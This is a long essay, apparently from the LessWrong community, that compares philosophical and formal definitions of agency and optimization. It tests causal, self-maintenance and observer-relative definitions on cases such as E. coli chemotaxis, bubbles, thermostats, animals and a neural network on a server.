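A causal definition depends on how a system would respond if circumstances changed, rather than on its history of learning. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems whose policy would change if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't fit this definition, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive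 to price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy and it moves the way it chose only 75% of the time. Otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If experimenters reverse the odds, so that the cheese is usually on the left, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that cares about cheese will switch once it has had enough trials to notice. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way.

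Further experiments can show what the mouse is after. The experimenters could hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to cheese. The experimenters also need to check that the mouse stops adapting to the cheese when its choice has no effect on where it goes. If it keeps adapting, something other than the consequences of its choice is causing it to adapt.

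The method can also identify which part of an optimizing system does the optimizing, a question Flint's definition left open. Filan's liver helps him earn money, but by this test Filan is trying to influence his bank balance and his liver is not. If a strange tax rule made a sluggish liver more profitable, his liver would not slow down, but Filan might well look for a way to benefit from the rule.

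A thermostat does not meet this definition, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room.

### A bacterium with its motor reversed

Suppose an engineer did the same experiment on *E. coli* by reversing the motors' response to phosphate-carrying CheY, so that it prolongs runs instead of causing tumbles. When the cell swims towards food, the amount of phosphate-carrying CheY falls as before, but the cell tumbles sooner. If the average run lengths in the earlier example are swapped, the cell drifts down the gradient at 1.7 micrometres per second, and after ten minutes it is on average a millimetre further from the food.

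Nothing in the chain from receptor to motor would correct this. The chain can restore its resting level of activity, but it cannot detect that longer runs now lead to less food, so it cannot reverse its rule. On this account, the cell fails as the thermostat does. Bi and colleagues made cells with altered receptors that did swim down a gradient, but the cells were avoiding a chemical relative of aspartate and may have lost nothing by it. A proper test would use a gradient in which swimming the wrong way harms the cells, and would give them time to change.

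The thought experiment depends on where an observer draws the boundary of the cell's policy. It treats the CheY signal as the output and the motor as part of the world, like the thermostat's heater. If the output is tumbling, the motor belongs to the policy, and reversing the motor changes the policy directly. The experimenter would then have to leave the cell alone and change what swimming achieves, perhaps by placing an attractant with no food value where food is scarcest. A cell with a fixed rule would fail this version too. But the choice of variables can matter, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues accept in *Agency from a causal perspective* that a system is an agent only relative to the variables in a particular model.

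The experimenter could test a shoot with a lamp that switches off whenever the shoot leans towards it. In the model by Bastien and colleagues, the shoot would bend, lose the light, straighten up and bend again, because the results of its bending don't change its sensitivities. The bubble has no output separate from the forces acting on it, so the experimenter would have nothing to reverse.

### When the lineage learns

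A large population of reversed bacteria might recover even if no cell in it could. Suppose one cell in ten million has a mutation that restores the normal response. That cell and its descendants find food and divide every hour, while the reversed cells divide every two hours, so the ratio of restored to reversed cells doubles every two hours. The two types are equally common after about 23 doublings, and after two days most of the population is swimming towards food again. The population's behaviour changed to suit the new consequences of swimming, but every reversed cell kept its old policy until it died or divided.

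Kenton and colleagues allow for this kind of adaptation. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater cooled the room, so under their definition, the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the processes that create them. By the same reasoning, a single *E. coli* cell is not an agent, but its lineage together with natural selection is.

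It is less clear whether the lineage also learns from deferred reward. Offspring are a delayed result of behaviour, but the rat's learning rule gave different amounts of credit to four separate actions, whereas selection among dividing cells favours or eliminates the whole cell. A useless trait can therefore spread because the cell that has it also swims well. Pope (2023) stresses in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the animals in one generation together take many billions of learning steps and lose the results when they die, while differences in reproduction only slightly change the balance of traits. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* argues that calling evolution an optimizer can do more harm than good, partly because evolution doesn't fit the definition by Hubinger and colleagues.

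MacDermott and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, count bacteria as goal-directed agents and treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A cold person puts on a coat, while a species may evolve thicker fur over many generations. MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes. By these measures, the imaginary population would adapt in about two days, and its individual cells would not adapt at all.

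If creators always count, though, almost everything useful becomes part of an agent. The manufacturer would make wider bottle caps if bottles had wider necks, so Filan's bottle cap would qualify along with the company that makes it. To avoid this, anyone judging whether something is an agent has to specify the unit and how long it has to adapt. A population of bacteria can adapt within two days even if a given cell doesn't adapt within its lifetime, and it doesn't help to ask which of these facts describes *the* bacterium.

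### Planners without memory and old dogs

Requiring learning also excludes some animals that most people would call agents. An animal could be born with an accurate map of its valley and the ability to plan, but be unable to form lasting memories. When it sees that a fallen tree has blocked the path, it works out another route, but the next morning it sets off for the blocked path again. It can't learn from reward, yet it has the model and the search that the most demanding definition requires.

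An old sheepdog has the opposite problem. It learned its whistles years ago but can no longer learn new ones. If the shepherd swapped the meanings of two whistles, it would keep running the wrong way. Versions of the learning view differ on whether these two animals are agents.

| Case | Can learn from reward now | Learned its behaviour (Dretske) | Would adapt if its actions had different effects (Kenton and colleagues) |
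|---|---|---|---|
| Rat in lever training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planner without memory | No | No | Yes, if it can perceive the change |
| Old sheepdog | No | Yes | No, for its whistle responses |
| Thermostat | No | No | No |

The planner counts as an agent if the definition requires adaptation by any means, since planning is then a very fast way of adapting. One way to include the sheepdog is to follow Dretske and look at its past. But then an exact copy of the dog, assembled by chance, would herd sheep equally well without being an agent, and an observer could not tell which was which by examining them. Another option is to accept that the old dog is no longer an agent in its responses to whistles, though it may still be one in other parts of its life, such as finding the warmest place to sleep.

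Separating a system that learns from one that only reacts is also harder than it looks. The rat in the example follows a fixed rule too, the temporal-difference formula, which determines its next action from everything that has happened to it. If that whole rule counts as the rat's policy, the policy never changes, and the rat only reacts to a very long input. The difference from *E. coli* is then that the rat's next choice depends on a record of what it did and the reward it got for doing it, while the cell's next tumble depends on a record of how much attractant there was.

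## Agency as the self-maintenance of an organism

The definitions so far apply equally to organisms and machines, but some theoretical biologists start from a difference between them. A thermostat left in a drawer will still be a thermostat in a year, while a bacterium stays a bacterium only by taking in food and using it to replace its own parts. On this view, an agent is a system whose activity keeps it in existence.

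Stuart Kauffman tentatively proposed that a physical system that acts on its own behalf must be able to reproduce and to carry out a thermodynamic work cycle. In a work cycle, a system uses energy to do work and then returns to its starting condition, as a steam engine does with each stroke of its piston. *E. coli* qualifies because it divides and uses energy from food to turn its motors and build its parts. Plants qualify in much the same way.

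Kauffman gives weight to growth and division, which the LessWrong replies mostly ignored. The pit that releases one bubble after another goes through something like a work cycle, since the expanding vapour does work by pushing water aside. But only the pit repeats the cycle, since each bubble rises once and bursts. The requirement to reproduce would also exclude a mule, which is sterile but seems to act on its own behalf as much as a horse does. Kauffman could reply that the mule's cells divide, but that would make the cells the agents rather than the mule.

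### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, do not require reproduction. They give three conditions, which they consider necessary and jointly sufficient.

The first requirement is individuality, meaning that the system must separate itself from its surroundings without relying on an observer to define the boundary. A cell meets this requirement because its chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together. A gas in a container does not, because the container sets its limits. More exactly, the system must be a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, makes at least one other possible, and would tend to run down in isolation.

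The system must also be the active source of its interaction with the environment, a condition Barandiaran and colleagues call interactional asymmetry. They doubt that energy use can settle whether a system meets this condition, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and still steers. A person diving off a cliff moves through the air much like a person falling off it, but the diver's own muscles started the fall. They therefore require that the system be able to change, at least some of the time, how it and its surroundings affect each other.

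Finally, the system must regulate the interaction according to its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail. A cell that fails to get food dies, whether or not anyone observes it, while a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of motion. Parkinson's tremors do not meet this condition, although the person's own body produces them.

| Case | Individuality | Active source of the interaction | Norms of its own |
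|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | No; it has a surface but does not build or repair it | No; buoyancy and currents move it | No; rising does not help it to last |
| *E. coli* | Yes | Yes; it drives its own motors | Yes, if its metabolism affects how it swims |
| Seedling | Yes | Yes; it bends by growing | Yes; light supplies the energy for growth |
| Neural network on a server | No; engineers decide what belongs to it | Doubtful; it runs when someone sends it an input | No; engineers choose its objective |

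Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly classify the bacterium as an agent. They also say that life is sufficient for agency, which makes the plant an agent too. But their classification applies to particular interactions, not to everything an organism does. For example, a cell is not acting when water enters it by passive osmosis, even if the water benefits it.

### Scrambling the information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, proposed a way to measure self-maintenance. A system has information about its surroundings if its state is correlated with theirs. To find out whether that information helps the system survive, an experimenter breaks the correlation, leaves everything else alone and compares the results:

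value of information = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Here *V* is the system's viability, which measures how far it still exists after a chosen time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use negative entropy, which is high when a system stays within a narrow range of states, as living things must. A simpler choice is the probability that the system is still alive. They suggest that a system is an agent to the extent that it has this useful kind of information.

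Birds that store food in a forest depend on remembering where they put it. If an experimenter moved the birds to random places, more of them would die within a year, whereas rocks swapped between fields would last just as long.

Only some of a system's information may be useful. In one of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's models, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle, knowing where the food is. It can eat food in its own place or an adjacent one, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Knowing the exact place takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The three cases that matter have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so the useful information is about 1.37 bits.

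Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, applied the measure to a simulated bacterium on a grid of 100 squares. At each step the bacterium senses the amount of food, on a scale from 0 to 9, in its own square and the eight around it. It keeps going straight unless the amount has fallen or is zero, and then it moves at random. Its weight starts at 1, drops by 0.05 per step and rises by 0.2 whenever it lands on food, so it starves after 20 steps if it never finds any. The food source keeps moving.

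Brand and colleagues then capped the amount that the bacterium could sense. With a cap of four, for example, it could not tell four from eight. Over 20,000 runs, survival hardly fell with caps from eight down to four, but fell markedly with caps of three or less. When food was scarcest, a cap of three was enough to keep survival within 10% of normal, probably because there was less food to sense.

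Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, found a similar threshold for a simulated forager that can sense the direction of food. They spread the sensor's error evenly over a fraction *η* of a full circle, which leaves log₂(1/η) bits of information, or 3 bits when the error covers an eighth of the circle. The forager lived about as long as it did with a perfect sensor until the error passed a critical amount, after which its expected lifetime dropped sharply.

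None of these papers tests a bubble, but the method is easy to adapt. One could scramble a bacterium's information by giving it the receptor signals of a cell somewhere else. For a bubble, one could replace the pushes from the surrounding water with those that another bubble received at the same depth. The bubble would still rise and burst at about the usual time, so its information has almost no value.

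The result depends on which surroundings the experimenter swaps. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give hurricanes a low score because a hurricane survives being moved to another patch of warm ocean, though it would not survive over cold land. Similarly, in a pan of water that is not yet fully boiling, steam bubbles last near the hot base and collapse in the cooler water above. Moving them to random heights would destroy many of them and make their positions look like valuable information. A bacterium in well-stirred broth would lose nothing by being moved at random, because food is equally plentiful everywhere.

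Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the scientist chooses the viability function, the timescale, the boundary of the system and the range of surroundings. This partly supports the claim that agency depends on a frame of reference. They suggest making some of these choices less arbitrary by looking for the choices that give the highest scores.

### A neural network on a server

Barandiaran and colleagues say a system should not serve as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, for instance by optimizing a fixed function. This excludes an ordinary neural network on a server, however capable, because engineers choose its training objective, a company pays for its electricity, and technicians replace broken parts.

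This makes the definition a poor guide to what artificial systems might do. It would count bacteria as agents but exclude a planning program that pursued a harmful goal for months without doing anything to maintain itself.

Defenders of the definition consider this the right result. They hold that the program's goal belongs to the people who set it, and that an agent must benefit or suffer from what it does in a way that affects its continued activity. They may be right about whose goal it is, but that would not make the program less dangerous.

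Machines could one day meet this definition. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk points out that the three conditions do not mention being alive, and considers whether systems made up of people and machines could meet them. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that patterns of behaviour, such as habits, might maintain themselves much as a metabolism does. A program that earned money to rent its own servers would come closer to meeting the definition than a more capable program that did not.

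The scrambling measure gives a less definite result for networks, because the result depends on the time span considered. Suppose someone shuffled the questions sent to many copies of a chatbot, so that each user received an answer to somebody else's question. All the copies would probably still be running an hour later, but within a year the company running them might have shut them down for lack of customers.

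### Attractants that are not food

If a bacterium's norms come from its need to survive, its swimming should depend in some way on whether it gets fed. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler published evidence that in *E. coli* it does not. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) recounts Adler's finding that the cells swim towards some chemicals they cannot metabolize and ignore others that they metabolize extensively. Some mutants no longer swam towards certain attractants but could still use them as food. Adler concluded that whether the cells swim towards a chemical depends on whether it stimulates their receptors.

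Under the scrambling measure, information about a useless attractant has no value, or negative value if it draws the cell away from food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also assign negative value to the information used by an imaginary mutant that senses food and swims away from it. They count negative values as an advantage of their theory, because meaningful information should be able to mislead. A person who eats a calorie-free sweetener when hungry has made a mistake but is still an agent. However, the person can learn about the sweetener and choose something else, whereas the cell's receptors keep responding to the useless chemical.

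Egbert and colleagues reply that Adler's picture is incomplete. Adler had reported that glycerol, which *E. coli* metabolizes, does not attract the bacterium, but later researchers saw cells swim towards it at similar concentrations. There is also evidence that metabolism affects how *E. coli* responds to oxygen, succinate and the amino acid proline. The link is stronger in the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*. Blocking its metabolism of one attractant stops it from moving towards that attractant but not towards others, and similar chemicals that it cannot metabolize do not attract it.

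Egbert and colleagues also built a model showing that a cell could navigate by its metabolism alone. Inside each simulated bacterium, a catalyst uses energy and raw material from the surroundings to make more of itself, and it gradually breaks down. The more catalyst there is, the more likely the cell is to tumble, so a well-fed cell tumbles on the spot and a hungry one swims away. The cell has no receptors, and a chemical that does not benefit its metabolism cannot attract it. They do not claim that *E. coli* works this way.

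*E. coli* may well use both kinds of control. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, notes that cells without the usual chemotaxis machinery still manage a limited form of chemotaxis. In Egbert's simulations, cells that responded only to food died in some survivable conditions, as did cells that responded only to their metabolism. Cells that could switch between the two responses survived in more conditions.

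The bacterium that Barandiaran and colleagues classify as an agent is specifically one whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism. *E. coli* might therefore count as an agent when it swims towards oxygen but not when it follows a chemical it cannot use.

### A part or the whole organism

The philosopher Hugh Desmond argues in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* (2023) that an agent's behaviour must come from the whole organism. He would not count either kind of swimming as agency merely because it helps the cell. Chemotaxis may be the function of one part, which natural selection shaped because it was useful. In that case the bacterium doesn't cause its own behaviour any more than a robot lawnmower does.

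Barandiaran and colleagues cannot easily dismiss this objection. They hold that a subsystem that follows a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the rest of the system, acts on the system from outside. The receptor pathway that Adler studied seems to fit that description. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to classify useful reflexes that operate independently of the rest of the organism.

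Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, offer a possible explanation of how a part can act for the whole organism. They describe the flagella as a production mechanism and the receptor pathway as a control mechanism that decides when and how to use them. The cell builds, repairs and powers the control mechanism, which in turn helps to keep the cell alive, so the mechanism's decisions are the organism's. On this account, however, decisions are very common. Bechtel and Bich say that even a single enzyme makes one when a molecule binds to it and changes how fast it works.

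Desmond instead proposes that an agent weighs competing goals and settles on a course of action that natural selection has not already determined. This is stricter than Oliver Sourbut's use of "deliberation", which requires only that there be more than one candidate. Suppose a gazelle is grazing when a lion approaches. Evolution has given the gazelle mechanisms for feeding and for fleeing, but perhaps no rule for this exact combination of hunger, distance and available grass. Desmond compares the gazelle's choice to symmetry breaking in physics, as when a cooling magnet becomes magnetised in one direction although none was favoured beforehand.

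A rock balanced on a ridge also falls one way or the other. Desmond replies that the laws of motion already determine what the rock does, and that the relevant question about an organism is whether natural selection has determined its behaviour in advance. But the laws of motion apply to the gazelle too, so this reply works only if agency depends on which explanation is most useful. Desmond accepts that it does, and that the answer may change with new evidence. A behaviour could then stop counting as agency when a biologist discovers the evolved rule behind it, even though the animal has not changed.

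A later version of *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* applies the test to *E. coli*. The bacterium has receptors for both attractants, such as aspartate and ribose, and repellents, such as leucine and some metal ions, so it can receive conflicting signals. When signals conflict, the cells sometimes pause, which suggests that neither goal yet outweighs the other. The paper leaves open whether *E. coli* passes the test, because nobody knows whether evolution has also fixed how cells resolve such conflicts. Finding out would require detailed studies of individual cells in closely controlled surroundings.

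The same paper questions whether biology needs a concept of agency at all. Desmond compares it to an expensive new tool offered to a contractor whose existing tools already do every job. Biologists can explain much goal-directed behaviour through natural selection and the mechanisms it has produced, so showing that an organism pursues goals does not justify adding the concept. Its supporters need to find something that only agency can explain. The scrambling experiments are useful, but they do not meet this requirement, because Brand and colleagues would have found the same threshold if they had called their bacterium a machine.

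## Agency as an observer's useful description

If biologists can do without the concept of agency, as Desmond suspects, the word may describe the people who use it more than the organisms they study. The commenter who raised the example of boiling water in the 2018 LessWrong discussion took the strongest form of this view, arguing that optimizers exist only in the minds of observers and that bubbles seem lifeless because people understand them. The commenter thought that someone who fully understood the physics of a worm might even see its squirming as more like a bubble's wobble than like a person's reaction to pain.

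People see goals where there may be none. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), simple patterns of motion can make observers think that something is alive and has intentions. So the impression that a bubble is trying to reach the air is weak evidence that it has a goal.

The claim that understanding a system removes its agency is harder to defend. Daniel Filan replied with the counterexample of UCB (upper confidence bound), a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best. For each machine, it adds a bonus to the average payout so far. In a common version, the bonus is √(2 ln *t* / *n*) after *t* plays in total and *n* on that machine. The program then plays the machine with the highest sum. If one machine has paid 0.5 on average over 90 plays and another has paid 0.4 over 10, the sums are about 0.82 and 1.36, so the program plays the machine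 it has played less. Filan can understand the program and reproduce it at will, but it still seems to him to be an optimization algorithm.

The commenter, who was unsure how UCB worked, answered that there still seemed to be an agent following the algorithm. But in saying so the commenter conceded the point, since understanding the algorithm did not make the agent disappear. On the commenter's view, *E. coli* should also have become less of an agent as biologists worked out what CheA and CheY do. Another participant asked whether any concepts exist outside human minds. If none do, dependence on human minds is no more an objection to "optimizer" than to "bubble".

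### Dennett's real patterns

Daniel Dennett's view is more moderate. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to the thing's parts. From the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

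The intentional stance works for people and most animals, and to a lesser extent for many other things. For example, Dennett recommends that gardeners in places with late spring storms choose apple trees that are slow to conclude that spring has come. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best path to the ground but can be tricked into taking another.

Dennett requires a description in terms of beliefs and desires to have predictive power. Without that requirement, the definition would seem to let everything in. A lectern, for example, behaves as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excludes it because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, and chose its beliefs to fit. An observer who watches a bubble get stuck under a jar and then says that it wanted to be there is also fitting a desire to a known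 outcome.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. If Martians could predict all human behaviour from the motions of particles, they would not need the intentional stance, so people would apparently be agents only to observers of limited intelligence. Dennett replies that the Martians could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares and still not notice that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. In Dennett's view, an observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

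*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes this more exact with a picture of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with some errors, describing the bars and listing the exceptions is shorter. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so 20 exceptions take about 200 bits. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

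Several patterns can be real in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on the next dot using a simple pattern with many errors, and Brown, who uses a more complicated pattern with few. If each accepts only odds that allow for his errors, both get rich. Similarly, someone betting on where most of a population of *E. coli* will be in an hour could do well by assuming that the cells seek sugar, while someone betting on one cell's next tumble would need to know the recent sugar concentrations around it.

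Dennett's best case against the 2018 commenter is the Game of Life, where a single known rule determines everything. A pattern of about 10 trillion cells could work as a general-purpose computer and play chess against itself. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps, or by looking for a good chess move. The observer understands the physics completely in both cases, but treating the pattern as a chess player takes far less work.

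The intentional stance can save the same effort with some machines outside the Game of Life. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the stance as increasingly useful for AI agents, and gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal.

### Predicting moves from where they lead

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2026), an entry on LessWrong, applies a similar test to optimizers. Someone playing against the chess program Stockfish can predict its win much more easily than its next move. Its moves make sense mainly because of the position they eventually lead to. To predict the path of a ball rolling down a complicated mountain, however, an observer should work out which way is steepest at each point, until the ball gets stuck in a pit. Assuming that the ball picks a quick route to the bottom and avoids the pits would give the wrong answer. Stockfish is therefore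 more of an optimizer than the ball, even if an observer could know Stockfish's workings in more detail.

Filan (2018) objects to definitions of this kind. If an optimizer is defined as something an observer can't usefully predict mechanically, it stops being an optimizer once somebody has its source code and enough computing power to run it. Yudkowsky's wording partly avoids this problem because it depends on which explanation gives more leverage, not on whether that explanation is the only one available. But anyone who, like Filan, wants to inspect a program before running it still has to find out what it would do.

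By Yudkowsky's test, the bubble resembles the ball, since it moves up at each point and gets trapped. The bacterium is a less clear case. Its next tumble depends on the last few seconds, not on where the tumble will lead, but an observer who knows where the sugar is can easily predict which way the bacterium will drift.

*Optimization* also measures optimization in bits, as log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the chance of doing at least as well without the optimizing process. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits. The simplified *E. coli* described earlier ends up an average of 1 mm higher after ten minutes, with a typical scatter of 0.7 mm. A cell with the same scatter but no drift would get that far about 8% of the time, so the average result scores about 3.7 bits. A bubble would score far more if we compared it with a bubble that had no buoyancy, so this measure and the predictive test can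 rank the two differently.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A "device" is a system described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is one described by a goal that it pursues, perhaps imperfectly. Let *D* be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the device hypotheses, and *A* the same average over the agent hypotheses. If the observer starts by giving agents and devices a probability of 1/2 each, then

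P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device would choose its move from its previous move and whatever was directly in front of it. An agent would know the layout and try to reach one of the balloons. The scores below are −ln *D* and −ln *A*, so lower is better, and each extra point means the behaviour is about 2.7 times less probable.

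| Behaviour | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

In another trial the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. The device score was 64.5. If agents had to keep the same goal throughout, their score was 92.1, which made a device about a trillion times more probable than an agent. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score for the same moves fell to 30.3, which made an agent about 700 trillion times more probable than a device.

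A system does not have to search for options to count as an agent on this definition. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. It only reacts to the board, but describing it mechanically would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. A falling stone is better described mechanically, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. Orseau and colleagues treat a thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

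### A bubble under a jar and a bacterium's track

The same calculation works for simplified versions of the bubble and the bacterium. Suppose a bubble is under an inverted jar, and each second it can stay put or move left, right or down. The device hypothesis is that it rises when it can and otherwise stays put. The agent hypothesis is that it wants to reach the open air and knows where the rim is. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/2, assigns a probability of 0.9 to the move it predicts, and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three.

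The bubble stays still for ten seconds. Each second of stillness has a probability of 0.9 under the device hypothesis and 0.033 under the agent hypothesis, a ratio of 27. After ten seconds the ratio is 27¹⁰, or about 200 trillion to one in favour of the device hypothesis.

But suppose the agent hypothesis is instead that the bubble wants to be as high as possible at every moment and never looks ahead. Staying put is then its best move too. Both hypotheses give the behaviour the same probability, so the bubble has a 50% chance of being an agent.

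The bacterial data are the ten-minute track of the simplified *E. coli*, with 250 runs each way that average 1.2 seconds upwards and 1.0 seconds downwards. Under the device hypothesis, the bacterium follows the usual rule, with random headings and longer runs when the concentration is rising. An agent that wanted sugar and could pick its heading should nearly always choose up. If it chooses up with probability 0.9, the probability of one run each way is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the device. Ten runs each way are therefore about 27,000 times as likely under the device hypothesis.

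An agent hypothesis that allows for the cell's limitations does much better. Suppose the cell wants sugar but can only decide when to tumble, and has only the past few seconds to go on. Running longer when things are improving is then a sensible policy. If this hypothesis predicts the same average run lengths as the device hypothesis, the two tie. If the only device the observer considers is a cell that ignores sugar and makes runs averaging 1.1 seconds in both directions, the agent wins by about 8 to 1. (This assumes that a run is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has lasted.)

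| Device hypotheses allowed | Agent hypotheses allowed | Probability that the bacterium is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs longer when sugar is rising | Wants sugar and picks its heading | Almost 0 |
| Runs longer when sugar is rising | Both agents, equally weighted | 33% |
| Runs longer when sugar is rising | Wants sugar but picks only when to tumble | 50% |
| Ignores sugar | Wants sugar but picks only when to tumble | 89% |

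The bubble and the bacterium can both reach 50%, so fit to behaviour does not separate them, but simplicity might. In their general version, Orseau and colleagues weight each hypothesis by 2^−ℓ, where *ℓ* is the number of bits needed to describe it. Buoyancy is a simpler explanation than a desire for height combined with an inability to look ahead, so the bubble would be classed as a device, like the stone. For the bacterium, "it swims for longer when sugar is rising" is about as simple as "it wants sugar and can only choose when to tumble", which puts it near the thermostat.

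These weights also depend on the observer. If the devices include every possible program, some contain a planner and a goal, so devices can imitate any agent with a fixed amount of extra code. Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing slow programs, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the agent hypotheses aren't penalized for the time planning takes. They suggest compensating by reducing an agent's weight from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ, where ℓ is the number of bits needed to describe its goal. For a 10-bit goal, this changes the weight from about one in a thousand to one in a million.

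### When every goal is allowed

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) examines what happens when an observer may attribute any goal and any beliefs to a system. It describes the system only by its policy, and pairs it with an imagined environment that responds to its outputs. At each step a success may also occur, which the system can't necessarily detect. The environment represents what the system believes and what it wants. The observer may attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system if no other policy has a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

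Every system passes this test for some environment, because every policy is optimal in an environment where success is certain. A stricter test requires an environment in which the system's policy is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues proved that a policy passes this stricter test if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, an observer can imagine an environment in which any departure from it makes success impossible. An observer could therefore describe a stone as believing that it must roll exactly as it does. A random policy fails because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, which must also be optimal if the mixture is. A clock therefore passes the stricter test, but *E. coli* fails it because its runs vary randomly in length.

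When memory is limited, a random policy can be better than any deterministic one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. In a simple version, the driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether one has already gone by. Always turning off leads to the wrong exit, and never turning off misses both. Turning off with probability *p* at each exit succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when *p* is 1/2. For a driver with no memory, this is the only optimal policy. A bacterium that remembers only a few seconds and can't choose its heading may be in a similar position.

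The attributed beliefs also change in an orderly way, though not always towards the truth. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at once and entering situation X. Otherwise it enters Y, where it needs to do B to succeed. It can't tell X from Y, so it should do B, which can only affect its success in Y. An observer would therefore describe it as believing that it is in Y, although it is probably in X. McGregor and colleagues showed that beliefs updated as if success had not yet happened always remain a permissible description of an optimal system with no limits on its policy.

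They conclude that it may be impossible, even in principle, to tell agents from non-agents by behaviour alone. Orseau and colleagues can reply that they compare weights rather than only checking whether some goal fits, so a contrived goal with a long description counts for little. McGregor and colleagues accept that the stone's "belief" is unlikely to be a fruitful explanation, but their framework does not yet rank attributions. Millhouse (2021) proposes that a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can translate its states into that pattern. This criterion might help, because a contrived interpretation would need a long program. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) also checks whether a system's internal states change as an agent's beliefs should.

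### Relative or arbitrary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on a reference frame. They divide the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues into four, each of which requires an observer to choose something. The observer has to choose the system's boundary, the variables used to decide whether it causes its own actions, a rule for which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Without such a rule for goals, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have 20°C as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Behaviour can't rule these goals out, because any behaviour is optimal if every outcome is worth zero to the system.

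These choices, which Abel and colleagues call arbitrary, need not make the resulting quantity arbitrary. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger sitting on a train may be moving at 100 km/h relative to the ground and 0 km/h relative to the seat. Both figures are correct, anyone can convert one into the other, and all observers agree on how fast two passengers are moving relative to each other (at speeds far below that of light).

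Agency has some of these features. Once the hypotheses and priors are fixed, anyone who does the calculation for the bacterium gets the same answer. Two observers who disagree only about the priors can convert each other's results, and they agree on how many times more probable the track is under one exact hypothesis than under another. But there is no comparable rule for converting results when the boundary changes, or when an observer allows a new kind of goal. Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of frames to future work.

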